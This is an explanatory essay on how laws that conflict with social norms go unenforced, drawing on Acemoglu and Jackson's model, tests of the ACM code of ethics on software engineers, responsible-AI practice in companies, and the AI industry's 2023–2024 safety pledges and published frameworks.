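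## A model of laws that conflict with norms

On Lake Victoria, skippers who thought that others used illegal nets were more likely to use them too, and some of the leaders who should have acted against the nets owned them. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) presents a mathematical model in which two such facts reinforce each other. People who break a law have little reason to report others who break it. A law that forbids what most people already do therefore turns many of the people who could have helped enforce it into law-breakers.

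Reports matter because officials see little wrongdoing themselves. Acemoglu and Jackson cite 2014 figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners showing that tips first exposed 42% of frauds, management reviews 16% and law enforcement agencies 2%. These figures cover only detected frauds, so they may overstate how often people report fraud.

### The payoffs

One of the model's examples is tax evasion by firms that do business together. Behaviour is a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of sales a firm hides, and a higher number means more harm to everyone else. Each person chooses a number and then meets a random partner. The law sets a cap. With some probability the government notices a breach, fines the law-breaker and forces her down to the cap. If the government doesn't notice, her partner can report her, with the same result, but only if the partner obeys the law, because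 an investigation would probably expose any breaches by the partner too.

With the subscripts simplified, a person's payoff is

u = −a(B − θ)² − (1 − a)(B − B′)² − ζₘB′ − ζₒS − Dφ,

where D = η + (1 − η)w if b > L, and D = 0 otherwise.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The level she would prefer |
| b | The level she chooses before meeting her partner |
| B | The level she ends up with, which is L if someone catches her above the cap and b otherwise |
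| B′ | The level her partner ends up with |
| S | The combined level of everyone else |
| a | The weight she puts on her own preference, between 0 and 1 |
| ζₘ, ζₒ | The harm to her from each unit of her partner's behaviour, and of everyone else's |
| L | The legal cap |
| η | The chance that the government notices a breach unaided |
| w | 1 if her partner reports her, 0 if not |
| φ | The fine |

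The second term is the loss to each firm when the two behave differently. If they hide different shares of the same sales, they will have trouble making their accounts agree.

In this model, a "norm" is the distribution of behaviour that people expect to encounter, whether or not anyone thinks that behaviour is right. It is therefore a broader idea than a working norm, and also includes any habit that people have reason to match.

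### When a person breaks the law

Anyone who obeys the law will report a partner who breaks it, because forcing the partner down to the cap reduces both the mismatch and the harm. A law-breaker therefore escapes only if her partner is a law-breaker too and the government notices nothing. If q is the share of people who break the law, her chance of escaping is (1 − η)q. For someone who would otherwise stay exactly at the cap, the condition for breaking the law in the paper's appendix reduces to

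(1 − η)q × G > [1 − (1 − η)q] × φ.

G is what she gains when she escapes. If she chooses level v and her law-breaking partner chooses v′, then

G = a(θ − L)² − a(v − θ)² − (1 − a)(v − v′)² − ζₘ(v′ − L),

averaged over the law-breakers she might meet. The first two terms measure how much closer she gets to the level she prefers. The third is her mismatch with another law-breaker. The last is the harm she could have prevented by obeying the law and reporting her partner.

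Suppose that the government notices 10% of breaches. The table shows how large the gain must be before breaking the law pays.

| Share of people who break the law | Chance of escaping | Gain needed, as a multiple of the fine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 10.1 |
| 50% | 45% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.2 |

When the government lowers the cap, people who prefer high levels give up more by obeying it, and those with the most to gain from breaking the law start to do so. They also stop reporting others, which makes everyone else less likely to be caught. People with somewhat smaller gains then break the law too, and reports become rarer still. The process stops before it reaches people who prefer a level at or below the cap, because they have nothing to gain from breaking the law.

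The same feedback can protect a law. If everybody else obeys, a person who breaks the law knows her partner will report her, so nobody wants to be the first. Full compliance is therefore always a possible outcome. When the fine is below a critical value, there are also at least two outcomes in which some people break the law. Acemoglu and Jackson suggest this could help explain why similar laws work so differently from place to place. They cite estimates that evasion left 30% of taxes unpaid in Greece in 2011 and 7% in the United Kingdom. But Greece also had a much larger shadow economy, and a comparison of two countries cannot isolate the effect of reporting.

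Law-breaking can also spread without any change in reporting. Engel found in *Crime as Conditional Rule Violation* that people were more likely to break a rule, and went further in breaking it, the more of their peers they saw breaking it. In a companion study with hypothetical cases, the effect was strongest for speeding and weaker for tax evasion. The skippers on Lake Victoria may have been copying one another, so their answers do not show that fear of being reported kept the others from breaking the law.

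### Sudden and gradual tightening

Acemoglu and Jackson add generations to study how norms change. Each person chooses a level once, when young, and first meets someone from the previous generation. People who obeyed the law of their youth may keep their old level when the law changes.

The numbers in this example are invented. All firms prefer to hide 60% of their sales, and at first they do. The government wants them to hide no more than 20%. In units of ten percentage points, the cap must come down from 6 to 2. A firm's cost is half the square of its distance from the level it prefers, plus half the square of its distance from its partner's level. Inspectors notice 10% of breaches, and the fine is 60. The example leaves out other harm.

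Suppose first that the cap drops to 2 at once. A new firm that obeys is 4 units from the level it prefers and 4 from its established partner, so it loses 16. If it secretly chooses 6 instead, it matches its partner, which won't report it because that would create a mismatch. The new firm then faces only a 10% chance of paying the fine and being stuck at the cap, an expected loss of 7.6, so it breaks the law.

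Firms in the next generation have partners that break the law. A firm that obeys can report its partner and force it down to 2, which leaves only a cost of 8 from missing its own preferred level. If the firm also breaks the law, its partner cannot report it, and its expected cost is 6.8. Because this is lower, the firm breaks the law, and so do firms in every later generation.

Now suppose that the cap falls by one unit per generation.

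| Generation | Cap | Partner's level | Cost of obeying | Lowest expected cost of breaking the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 6 | 1 | 6.1 |
| Second | 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7.4 |
| Fourth | 2 | 3 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Fifth and later | 2 | 2 | 8 | 68 |

Every generation obeys. The final cap, fine and number of inspections are the same as before, and obeying still costs a firm 8. But breaking the law now costs 68 instead of 6.8, because every partner obeys and would report a violation. The steps have to be small. If the cap fell by two units at a time, the second step would fail, because obeying would cost 10 and breaking the law would cost 7.9.

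Acemoglu and Jackson's general proof covers fewer cases than their conclusion does. For the gradual path, they assume that the weight on a person's own preference, a, is smaller than the expected fine from government detection alone, ηφ. Under that assumption, defiance of a sudden cap would last only one generation. The second generation could obey and report its partners, and it would lose less by missing its preferred level than from the expected fine. The two paths end in different places only if people care more about their own preferences than the proof allows, as the firms in the example do.

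Some historical cases resemble each path. France banned duelling in 1626 and executed some officers who defied the ban. Yet Acemoglu and Jackson (2014), in an earlier version of the paper, cite a count of 10,000 duels among French officers in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign (about 1685 to 1715). In an article for VoxEU, they contrast this with smoking bans, which spread gradually from restaurants and cinemas to offices and changed what people found acceptable. Maine's fishermen also took decades to accept notching, though mostly without compulsion. None of these cases shows what would have happened at a different pace, and smokers were also learning how dangerous smoking was while the bans spread.

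### Fines, inspections and stricter caps

A slightly heavier fine reduces the number of law-breakers, as one would expect. But the people who still break the law go further than before. The fine drives out the moderate law-breakers first. Those who remain can act freely only when they meet one another, so they choose a level to suit partners who are now more extreme on average. Each of them chooses

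v = aθ + (1 − a) × (the average preferred level among law-breakers).

Suppose again, with invented numbers, that preferred levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that a = ½. If everyone above 0.6 breaks the law, the average law-breaker prefers 0.8, and someone who prefers 0.9 chooses 0.85. If a heavier fine leaves only those above 0.8 breaking the law, the average rises to 0.9 and the same person chooses 0.9. People who already obeyed do not change, and total harm may go up or down.

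More frequent inspections have the same two effects. A large enough increase in fines or inspections removes every outcome except full compliance. Acemoglu and Jackson give the example of the federal civil rights laws, which conflicted sharply with norms in the American South but still changed them fairly quickly. In the model, a law can do that if the government enforces it hard enough to need little help from the public.

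A stricter cap usually leads more people to break the law, though each goes less far than before. The number of law-breakers falls instead if people are badly harmed by their partners' behaviour, because they then have a strong reason to obey the law so that they can still report their partners.

Reporting also fails when law-breakers can choose whom they deal with. Duellists and smugglers deal mostly with each other, whereas firms that evade tax may have to trade with honest firms, which could report them. A bad law can also make a good one harder to enforce if people who report a crime risk being questioned about their own offences. People who break an unreasonably strict drug law, for example, will then keep quiet about thefts and gangs. Acemoglu and Jackson therefore suggest that legalising common and fairly harmless behaviour could help the police deal with serious crime.

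If people lose something by reporting breaches, they will tolerate small ones even when they obey the law themselves, and the effective limit will be higher than the written one. Governments can offset this by rewarding people who report, or by offering amnesty to law-breakers who come forward.

Acemoglu and Jackson did not test any of these predictions against data. They list that as work still to be done.

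### Evidence that laws change norms

In the model, a law changes the norm only by changing what people do. A real law might also change what people think is acceptable, which would make a strict law less likely to fail. This effect is hard to show because societies tend to ban what they already dislike. To separate the two, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, ran experiments with 7,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and China, comparing acts just on either side of a legal limit. Driving at 71 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 69, so if people judge the two very differently where the limit is 70, the law is probably the reason.

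Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021) describe the British experiments in a working paper with the same title. The 1,248 participants read short stories about sex with someone near the age of consent, a shopkeeper selling alcohol to a youth, a traveller with undeclared cash, a drink-driver and a speeding driver. Each participant saw one version of each story, with the behaviour either just inside the legal limit or just outside it. They rated the behaviour on a four-point scale from very appropriate to very inappropriate. Most of them could win £30 by matching the most common answer, which gave them a reason to report what they thought society believed rather than their own opinion.

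The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1, on which neighbouring answers are two-thirds of a point apart. The table shows how far the average rating fell between the two versions closest to the limit, one on either side. The ranges cover the different samples and ways of asking.

| Story | Drop in rating at the legal limit |
|---|---|
| Age of consent | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Alcohol sold to a youth | 0.86 to 1.10 |
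| Undeclared cash | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Drink-driving | 0.38 to 0.61 |
| Speeding | 0.27 to 0.78 |

In the first three stories, crossing the legal limit lowered the average rating by more than one step on the answer scale. A month's difference in age or an extra €100 in cash hardly mattered when it did not cross the limit, and thresholds with no legal meaning did not produce similar drops. The effect was weaker for the two driving offences, and among students the estimate for speeding was not statistically significant. Lane and colleagues have some evidence that participants saw the driving offences as less deliberate and harder to detect. People may also be used to tolerating a few miles an hour over the limit, as the model predicts when reporting has a downside.

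*Equal before the (expressive power of) law?* (Goerges, Lane and colleagues, 2023) again found that laws influence norms, in an online sample of about 4,000 people. It found little sign that the effect differed by gender or race.

These results count against a model in which the only consequences of breaking the law are the fine and the mismatch. If people also think worse of someone who breaks it, a new cap has some support from the start. But the experiments are weaker evidence about laws that conflict with norms, because they covered laws already in force and acts very close to the limit, not a new law against something most people do. The characters in the stories also knew where the limit was, so participants may have disapproved of knowingly breaking the law more than of the act itself. And in Shasta County, knowing the law made no difference to what landowners expected of a good neighbour.

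### What a cap on harm leaves out

The law in the model limits harmful behaviour, and people break it because they want to do more harm than it allows. Someone who prefers to do less harm than the limit allows obeys the law. The model does not cover the farmers who broke the rotation rule to spare the last good pasture, because their own norm was more protective than the rule.

Acemoglu and Jackson mention that a law could also forbid low levels of behaviour, in which case a careful person could break it. Anyone who reported a partner for doing too little would push the partner towards more harmful behaviour and suffer from it herself, so she would report only if the mismatch between their behaviour bothered her more than the harm. Few people might therefore be willing to enforce a rule that demands too much grazing, even among those who obey it.

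The model also takes the law as given, and Acemoglu and Jackson list voting among the next things to add. A vote could matter a good deal where the same law can lead to either full compliance or widespread law-breaking, because the outcome then depends on what people expect of one another. Tyran and Feld's players expected more from the others after a rule had passed by vote. If members of a group reacted the same way to a new cap, the vote might be enough to get them to obey it at first, and their willingness to report one another could then keep them obeying.

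## Professional codes and the habits of software engineers

In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, inspectors and a fine enforce the law. A profession's code of ethics usually has little enforcement of either kind, so it depends on members who already agree with it or who are persuaded by reading it. Researchers have tested whether reading a code changes decisions by showing software engineers their profession's code and comparing their decisions with those of engineers who had not seen it.

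### How the computing profession adopted its code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for people who work in computing, adopted its first code of conduct in 1972, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*. The latest revision took two years and was published in July 2018. A task force wrote three drafts and invited comments on each. In the last round, members could also answer a survey on the individual principles. The task force would then recommend a draft to ACM's Council for approval, according to a description of the plan published at the start in the society's magazine, *Communications of the ACM*.

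The code is therefore the kind of collectively adopted rule that an organisation chooses on its members' behalf. Members agree to follow it, and they had more chance to change its wording than the farmers and villagers who voted on ready-made rules.

In *ACM Code of Ethics* (Communications of the ACM), the task force reports that it rewrote its guidance on avoiding harm because some commenters thought the principle ruled out military and police work. Others complained that "the public good" was too vague to mean anything, but the task force kept the phrase because it could find no better one for a worldwide readership.

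The third draft used "must" three times and "should" 76 times. The task force expected the principles to conflict at times. If an engineer "must" follow two principles and can follow only one, she violates the code whatever she does. With "should", she can explain why she put one principle first.

ACM (2018) asks computing professionals, in its final *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct*, to report signs of risk that might lead to harm. If their leaders do nothing, they may need to "blow the whistle", but only after a careful assessment, because a misguided report can itself do harm. Professionals should also have others review their work and resist inducements to neglect its quality. The code is stricter about machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's risks, its makers should either reassess them often as the system changes in use or not deploy it, according to Xconomy's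 *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*.

The code also covers rules that seem wrong. Professionals must obey laws and their employers' policies unless they have a compelling ethical justification for not doing so. They should consider challenging a bad rule through existing channels first, and they must accept responsibility if they break it. A farmer who broke the rotation rule to spare the last good pasture could have cited this passage in his defence.

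ACM's penalties are light. Nobody has to belong to ACM to write software for a living, so even expulsion would do most engineers little harm. Expulsion was the only sanction under the 1992 code, and the new code adds milder ones. Under ACM's published enforcement procedures, a member who disputes a finding may get a hearing before three randomly chosen members of the Council.

### Testing the code

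McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. They asked each participant to imagine starting a new job as a lead developer. They told a randomly chosen half that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

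Everyone then read 11 scenarios and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Seven scenarios came from questions that programmers had posted online, and four from an earlier study of corporate codes. In one, a developer could either copy company data to a personal drive to keep working at home or stay late at the office. Another resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected an official test and cut the car's pollution only during the test.

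Seeing the code made no significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any scenario. Excluding two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent 30 seconds on the page about the company did not change this result. In the emissions scenario, the published counts imply that 43% of the professionals who had seen the code were willing to write the test-evading software, compared with 38% of those who had not.

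The study could have missed a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, a gap on an evenly divided question had to reach roughly 19 percentage points to be significant, and more after the correction for testing 11 scenarios. In the scenario about a responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose the more popular answer, compared with 59% of those who had not. That gap could be chance or a real effect that a larger study would have confirmed.

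The comparison group had also just read that their new employer valued strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether the code added anything to a general appeal to ethics. Most participants probably needed no such appeal, since 100 of the 105 professionals said ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

The experiment also tested only a weak version of what a code is supposed to do, because participants spent just a few minutes with the document. They had no manager waiting for the software and no colleagues who might cite the code in an argument, and they reported what they would do, not what they had done. They had no part in adopting the code, so the experiment cannot show whether engineers who helped to write it would follow it more closely. In studies of other professions, some codes reduced unethical choices and others had no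 effect. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), his university's news service, that keeping an up-to-date code was still admirable, but the profession now had to ask what else could promote ethical behaviour.

McNamara and colleagues suggest that engineers may decide differently if they can connect a choice with a well-known scandal. After the questionnaire, 19 students said they had recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of them had been willing to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. But the study did not randomly assign students to know about the scandal, and those who follow such news may care more about ethics anyway. The measure of who recognised the story is also doubtful, because only one professional mentioned the scandal, even though it had been in the news around the world since 2015.

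### Norms that favour safety

Engineers have working norms that protect the people who use their software. One is code review, in which a colleague reads each change before it is added to the shared program and can ask for corrections. Many companies require it, but engineers also expect it of one another, and anyone who skips it may get complaints even if nothing breaks. Many engineers would review one another's work even if the ACM code did not call for it.

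Code review may also teach a rule better than a document that engineers read once. Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, cite research on "privacy champions", who promote privacy within their companies. These champions thought code reviews and practical training did more for privacy than the training for new employees.

Another such norm is the blameless incident report. After a failure, the engineers involved write down what happened, why their decisions seemed reasonable at the time and what should change, and the company does not punish them for honest mistakes. John Allspaw, then a senior engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, helped to popularise the practice with a 2012 essay. He argued that people who fear punishment leave out details that others need to prevent the next failure. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, law-breakers keep quiet about others because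 an investigation would expose them too. A blameless report removes much of that reason for silence, at least for accidents. It helps less when someone broke a rule on purpose and hopes to gain from it.

Neither code review nor incident reporting settles whether a company should release a product at all. A reviewer usually sees a small change and checks whether it works, and engineers write incident reports after something has gone wrong.

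### Deadlines, targets and reorganisations

In decisions about whole products, engineers deal with colleagues whose job is to make AI systems fair, safe or transparent. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former members of responsible-AI teams at technology companies. They found that product teams were mostly friendly and often said they wanted to help. One interviewee recalled that nobody opposed her suggestions, but teams would say they had no time because they had to launch.

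Company leaders set launch dates, and product managers decided how to use the time until then. Teams also worked towards numerical targets, such as revenue or monthly users, which affected promotions. Staff who wanted a change that might slow growth had to show that doing nothing would cost more, and they rarely had the data. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

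These interviews describe the industry around 2022, and companies have since given the work more formal support. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. Early studies often found that developers had never tested a system for fairness, or had done so only after a public complaint. Later studies found that many companies had regular procedures and specialist staff, and that some practitioners' performance goals included documentation. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 and found that they thought the industry was taking AI ethics more seriously.

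Practitioners still complain about a lack of time. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention companies putting other development work ahead of responsible AI. Studies from 2024 and 2025 describe schedules that leave room only for superficial tests, and managers who push back when a concern would delay a launch. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, 2025), based on interviews with 26 practitioners across 23 countries, also found that they had to balance fairness against delivery deadlines.

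Most of this evidence is what people told interviewers, and people who work on responsible AI may be especially likely to think that it gets too little time. Only two of the 161 studies included controlled experiments. Much of the research concerns fairness, privacy and explaining a model's decisions. It is less informative about the tests for dangerous capabilities in AI companies' safety frameworks, where a failure could be far more serious.

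### Which of these are working norms?

If a deadline is a working norm, engineers should consider missing it bad work, even when a safety check causes the delay. If it is only a pressure, they should welcome more time and use some of it for the check. Ali and colleagues' interviews fit the second description better. Product managers resisted recommendations that were likely to delay a launch, whereas reviews went more smoothly early in the design, when the launch was not yet close. But one director defended never having consulted his company's fairness team. He said small teams could not keep auditing every product, and each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. If his colleagues share that view, a rule requiring outside review would conflict with a working norm. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which fairness testing became habitual for some developers, especially where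 their employers supported it.

An engineer who skips a check only to meet a deadline is giving in to temptation, because launching on time helps her career and the omission may never be discovered. A manager whose promotion depends on the number of monthly users faces the same temptation.

Olson and colleagues' survey of 217 software practitioners, many of whom did not work on AI, also suggests that speed is not everyone's main value. Asked what their employer considered most when developing new features, 57% of the 180 who answered chose high quality, 17% user satisfaction, 14% investors' expectations and 12% deadlines. Of the 22 people who chose deadlines, 14 said that this priority interfered with ethical considerations. But "quality" covered performance as well as safety and accessibility, so someone who chose it may have been thinking of a fast program.

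Measured targets are harder to classify because management sets the revenue goals, but the wish for a number seems to be part of how engineers understand good work. When Ali and colleagues' interviewees recommended software for testing fairness, engineers asked whether they needed to reach 80% or 85%. They were willing to meet a requirement but wanted one they could test. The ACM code offers no such figures, and ACM says the code is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems. Here too, a rule could conflict with a working norm, because an engineer who follows the code may have to delay a release over a judgment she cannot measure, which her colleagues may regard as unprofessional.

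Safety frameworks with stated thresholds should suit engineers better, although people can still dispute whether a company met its own threshold before a release.

Many engineers also prefer to release small changes often, because a small change is easier to review and undo. A rule that requires weeks of testing before each release conflicts with that preference. Frequent releases make sense for a website, which a company can repair within minutes, but a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Engineers who learned their trade on websites might sincerely think that a long evaluation is bad practice. None of these studies examined whether they think so, or whether they had broken a safety rule for that reason.

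Some routines continue without anyone defending them. If training software scores everything a model writes by default, an engineer can break a rule against scoring the model's reasoning by leaving that setting unchanged, without having any opinion about the rule.

### Who pays for raising a concern

In technology companies, the person who reports a problem bears much of the risk. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, who had started his employer's AI ethics work, left because he expected to be the one who would have to blow the whistle, without protection. Others said that asking for a delay was risky because no formal step in the process called for it. The researchers contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice.

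*Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes emotional and moral fatigue among practitioners who keep raising fairness concerns at companies that reward speed and performance figures. If these practitioners give up, there may be nobody left to raise those concerns.

In Olson and colleagues' survey, a quarter of those who had noticed ethical problems in their employer's software said they could rarely or never intervene. About the same share of those who answered a question about their influence said that telling senior colleagues rarely or never changed the product. Ali and colleagues' interviewees thought that speaking up was riskier for people from marginalised groups, yet women and Black respondents in Olson and colleagues' survey were more likely than men and white respondents to feel that their employer valued their opinions. But more than half of the survey's respondents were either white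 men from richer countries or Black women from poorer ones, so the difference may be due to country or employer rather than gender or race.

Staff at the leading AI companies have further reasons to keep quiet, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). They may gain from a launch or a rise in the company's value, and may worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. If a review shows that the company knew about a danger and did nothing, a court could treat that as evidence of negligence. These are arguments about incentives, without data on how often employees stay silent. The paper recommends anonymous surveys, private interviews and whistleblower protection.

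At least one company has promised something similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's commitment to let employees report breaches of its framework anonymously and to protect them from retaliation. The paper gives xAI a score of 75% for encouraging staff to speak up, but notes that the framework contains few details. An engineer deciding whether to report a breach would want to know who reads the reports and how the company has treated people who sent them.

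## The AI industry's pledges of 2023 and 2024

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023. Most current frameworks follow from promises the companies made to governments, first at the White House in 2023 and then at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023, President Biden invited Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House. He announced that his administration had secured voluntary commitments from the seven companies (Broadband Breakfast, *Seven Tech Companies at White House Commit to Prevent AI Risks*, 2023). Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

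*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), published by the White House, contains eight pledges. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous faults (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They would guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. They would reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. They also promised to research risks to society and work on problems such as climate change.

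Pledges about particular models covered only those more powerful than any model already released. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulation covered the same issues. Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept their pledges.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more specific. The policy archive AGORA reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. The company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Companies could change their approach, but they had to explain the change publicly.

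### What a safety framework contains

In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing such a model. At the "Critical" threshold, where a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

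METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. The table shows some of the counts from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| Element | Frameworks that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
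| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

The Seoul text calls for thresholds and a promise to halt both development and release if safeguards fall short. METR's lists show that only six companies' frameworks had all of these: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates.

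### Who agreed and who is bound

The pledges were collective in that companies agreed to a common text, but it was executives who agreed to it. Broadband Breakfast's photograph of the White House event shows Biden with the heads of Inflection and Amazon's cloud business and the presidents of OpenAI and Meta. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul commitments require a company to consult the engineers who will have to follow the rules. Under the Seoul commitments, companies are asked to explain how governments, academics and the public take part in assessing risks, but that provision does not mention employees. In the White House text, companies promise to empower trust and safety teams, and staff are also treated as a possible security threat.

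Unlike voters in a referendum, companies that disliked the pledges could stay out, so there were no outvoted members like those who broke the rules in the Indiana experiment. But this makes selection a worse problem. Nobody imposed the pledges on companies at random, as the computer at Brown sometimes did with the fine, so if signatories behave well, they may be the companies that were already behaving well.

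Most engineers had their company's framework imposed on them by their employer, so the experiments on voting give little reason to expect extra compliance from them. But unlike students who receive a rule from an experimenter, engineers chose their employer, and some of them help to write its framework. An engineer who joined a company because of its safety policy may feel that the policy is hers even though she didn't vote on it. None of the studies of these pledges measured how common that is.

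The comparison with voting fits some breaches better than others. Executives usually make the final decision to release a model, so if a company releases one in violation of its framework, the people responsible probably helped adopt that framework. But an engineer who breaks a rule about how to train a model may have had no part in adopting it.

Companies can also amend the rule, which the Namibian farmers could not do. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. This partly satisfies Ostrom's principle that the people affected by a rule should be able to modify it. The company can modify its framework, but its engineers can't, and neither can the public, who would bear much of the harm if the safeguards failed.

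### Scores on the White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what the 16 signatories had disclosed by the end of 2024. It divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for each question if its own public documents showed that the answer was yes.

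Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 answers and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues call this level of agreement substantial, but random guessing would have produced agreement on about half. They blame much of the disagreement on vague wording. It is unclear, for instance, what a company must do to "advance privacy".

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that followed about 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because their business practices already fitted the pledges better.

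The next table shows the scores by pledge. Some signatories do little or no model development, so the right-hand column gives the average for the six (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers.

| Pledge | All 16 companies | Six Forum members |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 100% |
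| Public reports on models | 64% | 81% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 83% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 67% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 75% |
| Security of model weights | 17% | 44% |

The paper also gives 23% as the average for weight security. The difference comes from Palantir, which scores 0% in the text and 100% in the detailed results.

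### Did familiar pledges score higher?

If companies keep the promises that fit how their engineers already work, they should score well on red-teaming and badly on securing model weights. Software companies were used to testing their products by attacking them, and the White House text calls red-teaming "essential for building successful products". Securing the weights means restricting who can use them, which would probably be a nuisance to researchers who are used to copying a model and experimenting on it.

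Red-teaming scored higher than weight security, both among all signatories and among the six Forum members, but four other pledges scored higher still. Paying outsiders to report flaws was also an established practice in software, yet eight of the 16 companies scored zero for it. The pledge to work on society's greatest challenges scored poorly even among the Forum members, although it hardly affects how engineers work.

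The scoring method explains some of this. Seven companies documented red-teaming by their own staff and eight by outsiders, but only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had covered all the risks the pledge names. Without the question about covering those risks, the average for red-teaming would have been 47%. The 92% for marking AI-generated content is inflated, because companies that made no audio or image models automatically got full credit. The eight that did make them still averaged about 84%, and six of them helped run the body that sets an industry standard for such marks.

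Companies may have scored badly on weight security because they keep their defences secret. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that describing the defences in detail could help a thief. Meta, which scored 0%, also gave away the weights of its main models, so it had less to guard. Even if the low scores reflect weak security, good security is expensive as well as inconvenient, so a company could neglect it to save money, whatever its researchers thought of the restrictions.

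The pledge on public reports offers a better comparison, because its parts can often be checked in the same documents. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. Writing up a safety test is similar to writing up a performance test, but a report of impressive capabilities also advertises the company's product. This pattern fits self-interest better than norm conflict.

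All these scores measure just what companies disclosed. Only the pledge on public reports obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept another pledge in private and scored zero on it. A company could also score a point while doing things that worked against the pledge. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also cannot show what companies would have done without the pledges.

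### Who published a framework

The Seoul pledge to publish a framework is easier to check. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies before the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By March 2025, the month after the deadline, METR (2025) counted 12 companies with frameworks, 10 of them among the original 16 signatories.

Seven of those ten had therefore produced their first framework after signing. The pledge probably contributed, since it had a deadline and anyone could see whether a company had met it. Some of the seven might have written one anyway to prepare for European regulation.

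Four more companies joined the commitments later, bringing the total to 20. In December 2025 there were still twelve published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

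More recent evidence covers only some of the six. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, more than a year after the deadline, reports that Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework. It also recommends that Mistral publish a full one.

### How much the frameworks demand

A company can publish a framework that commits it to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies and analyses risks, what it does about them and who is responsible. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

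Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because of the benchmark, which SaferAI describes as aspirational because AI companies have had far less time than airlines to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best of the twelve frameworks' provisions on each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could promise much more without devising new provisions. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

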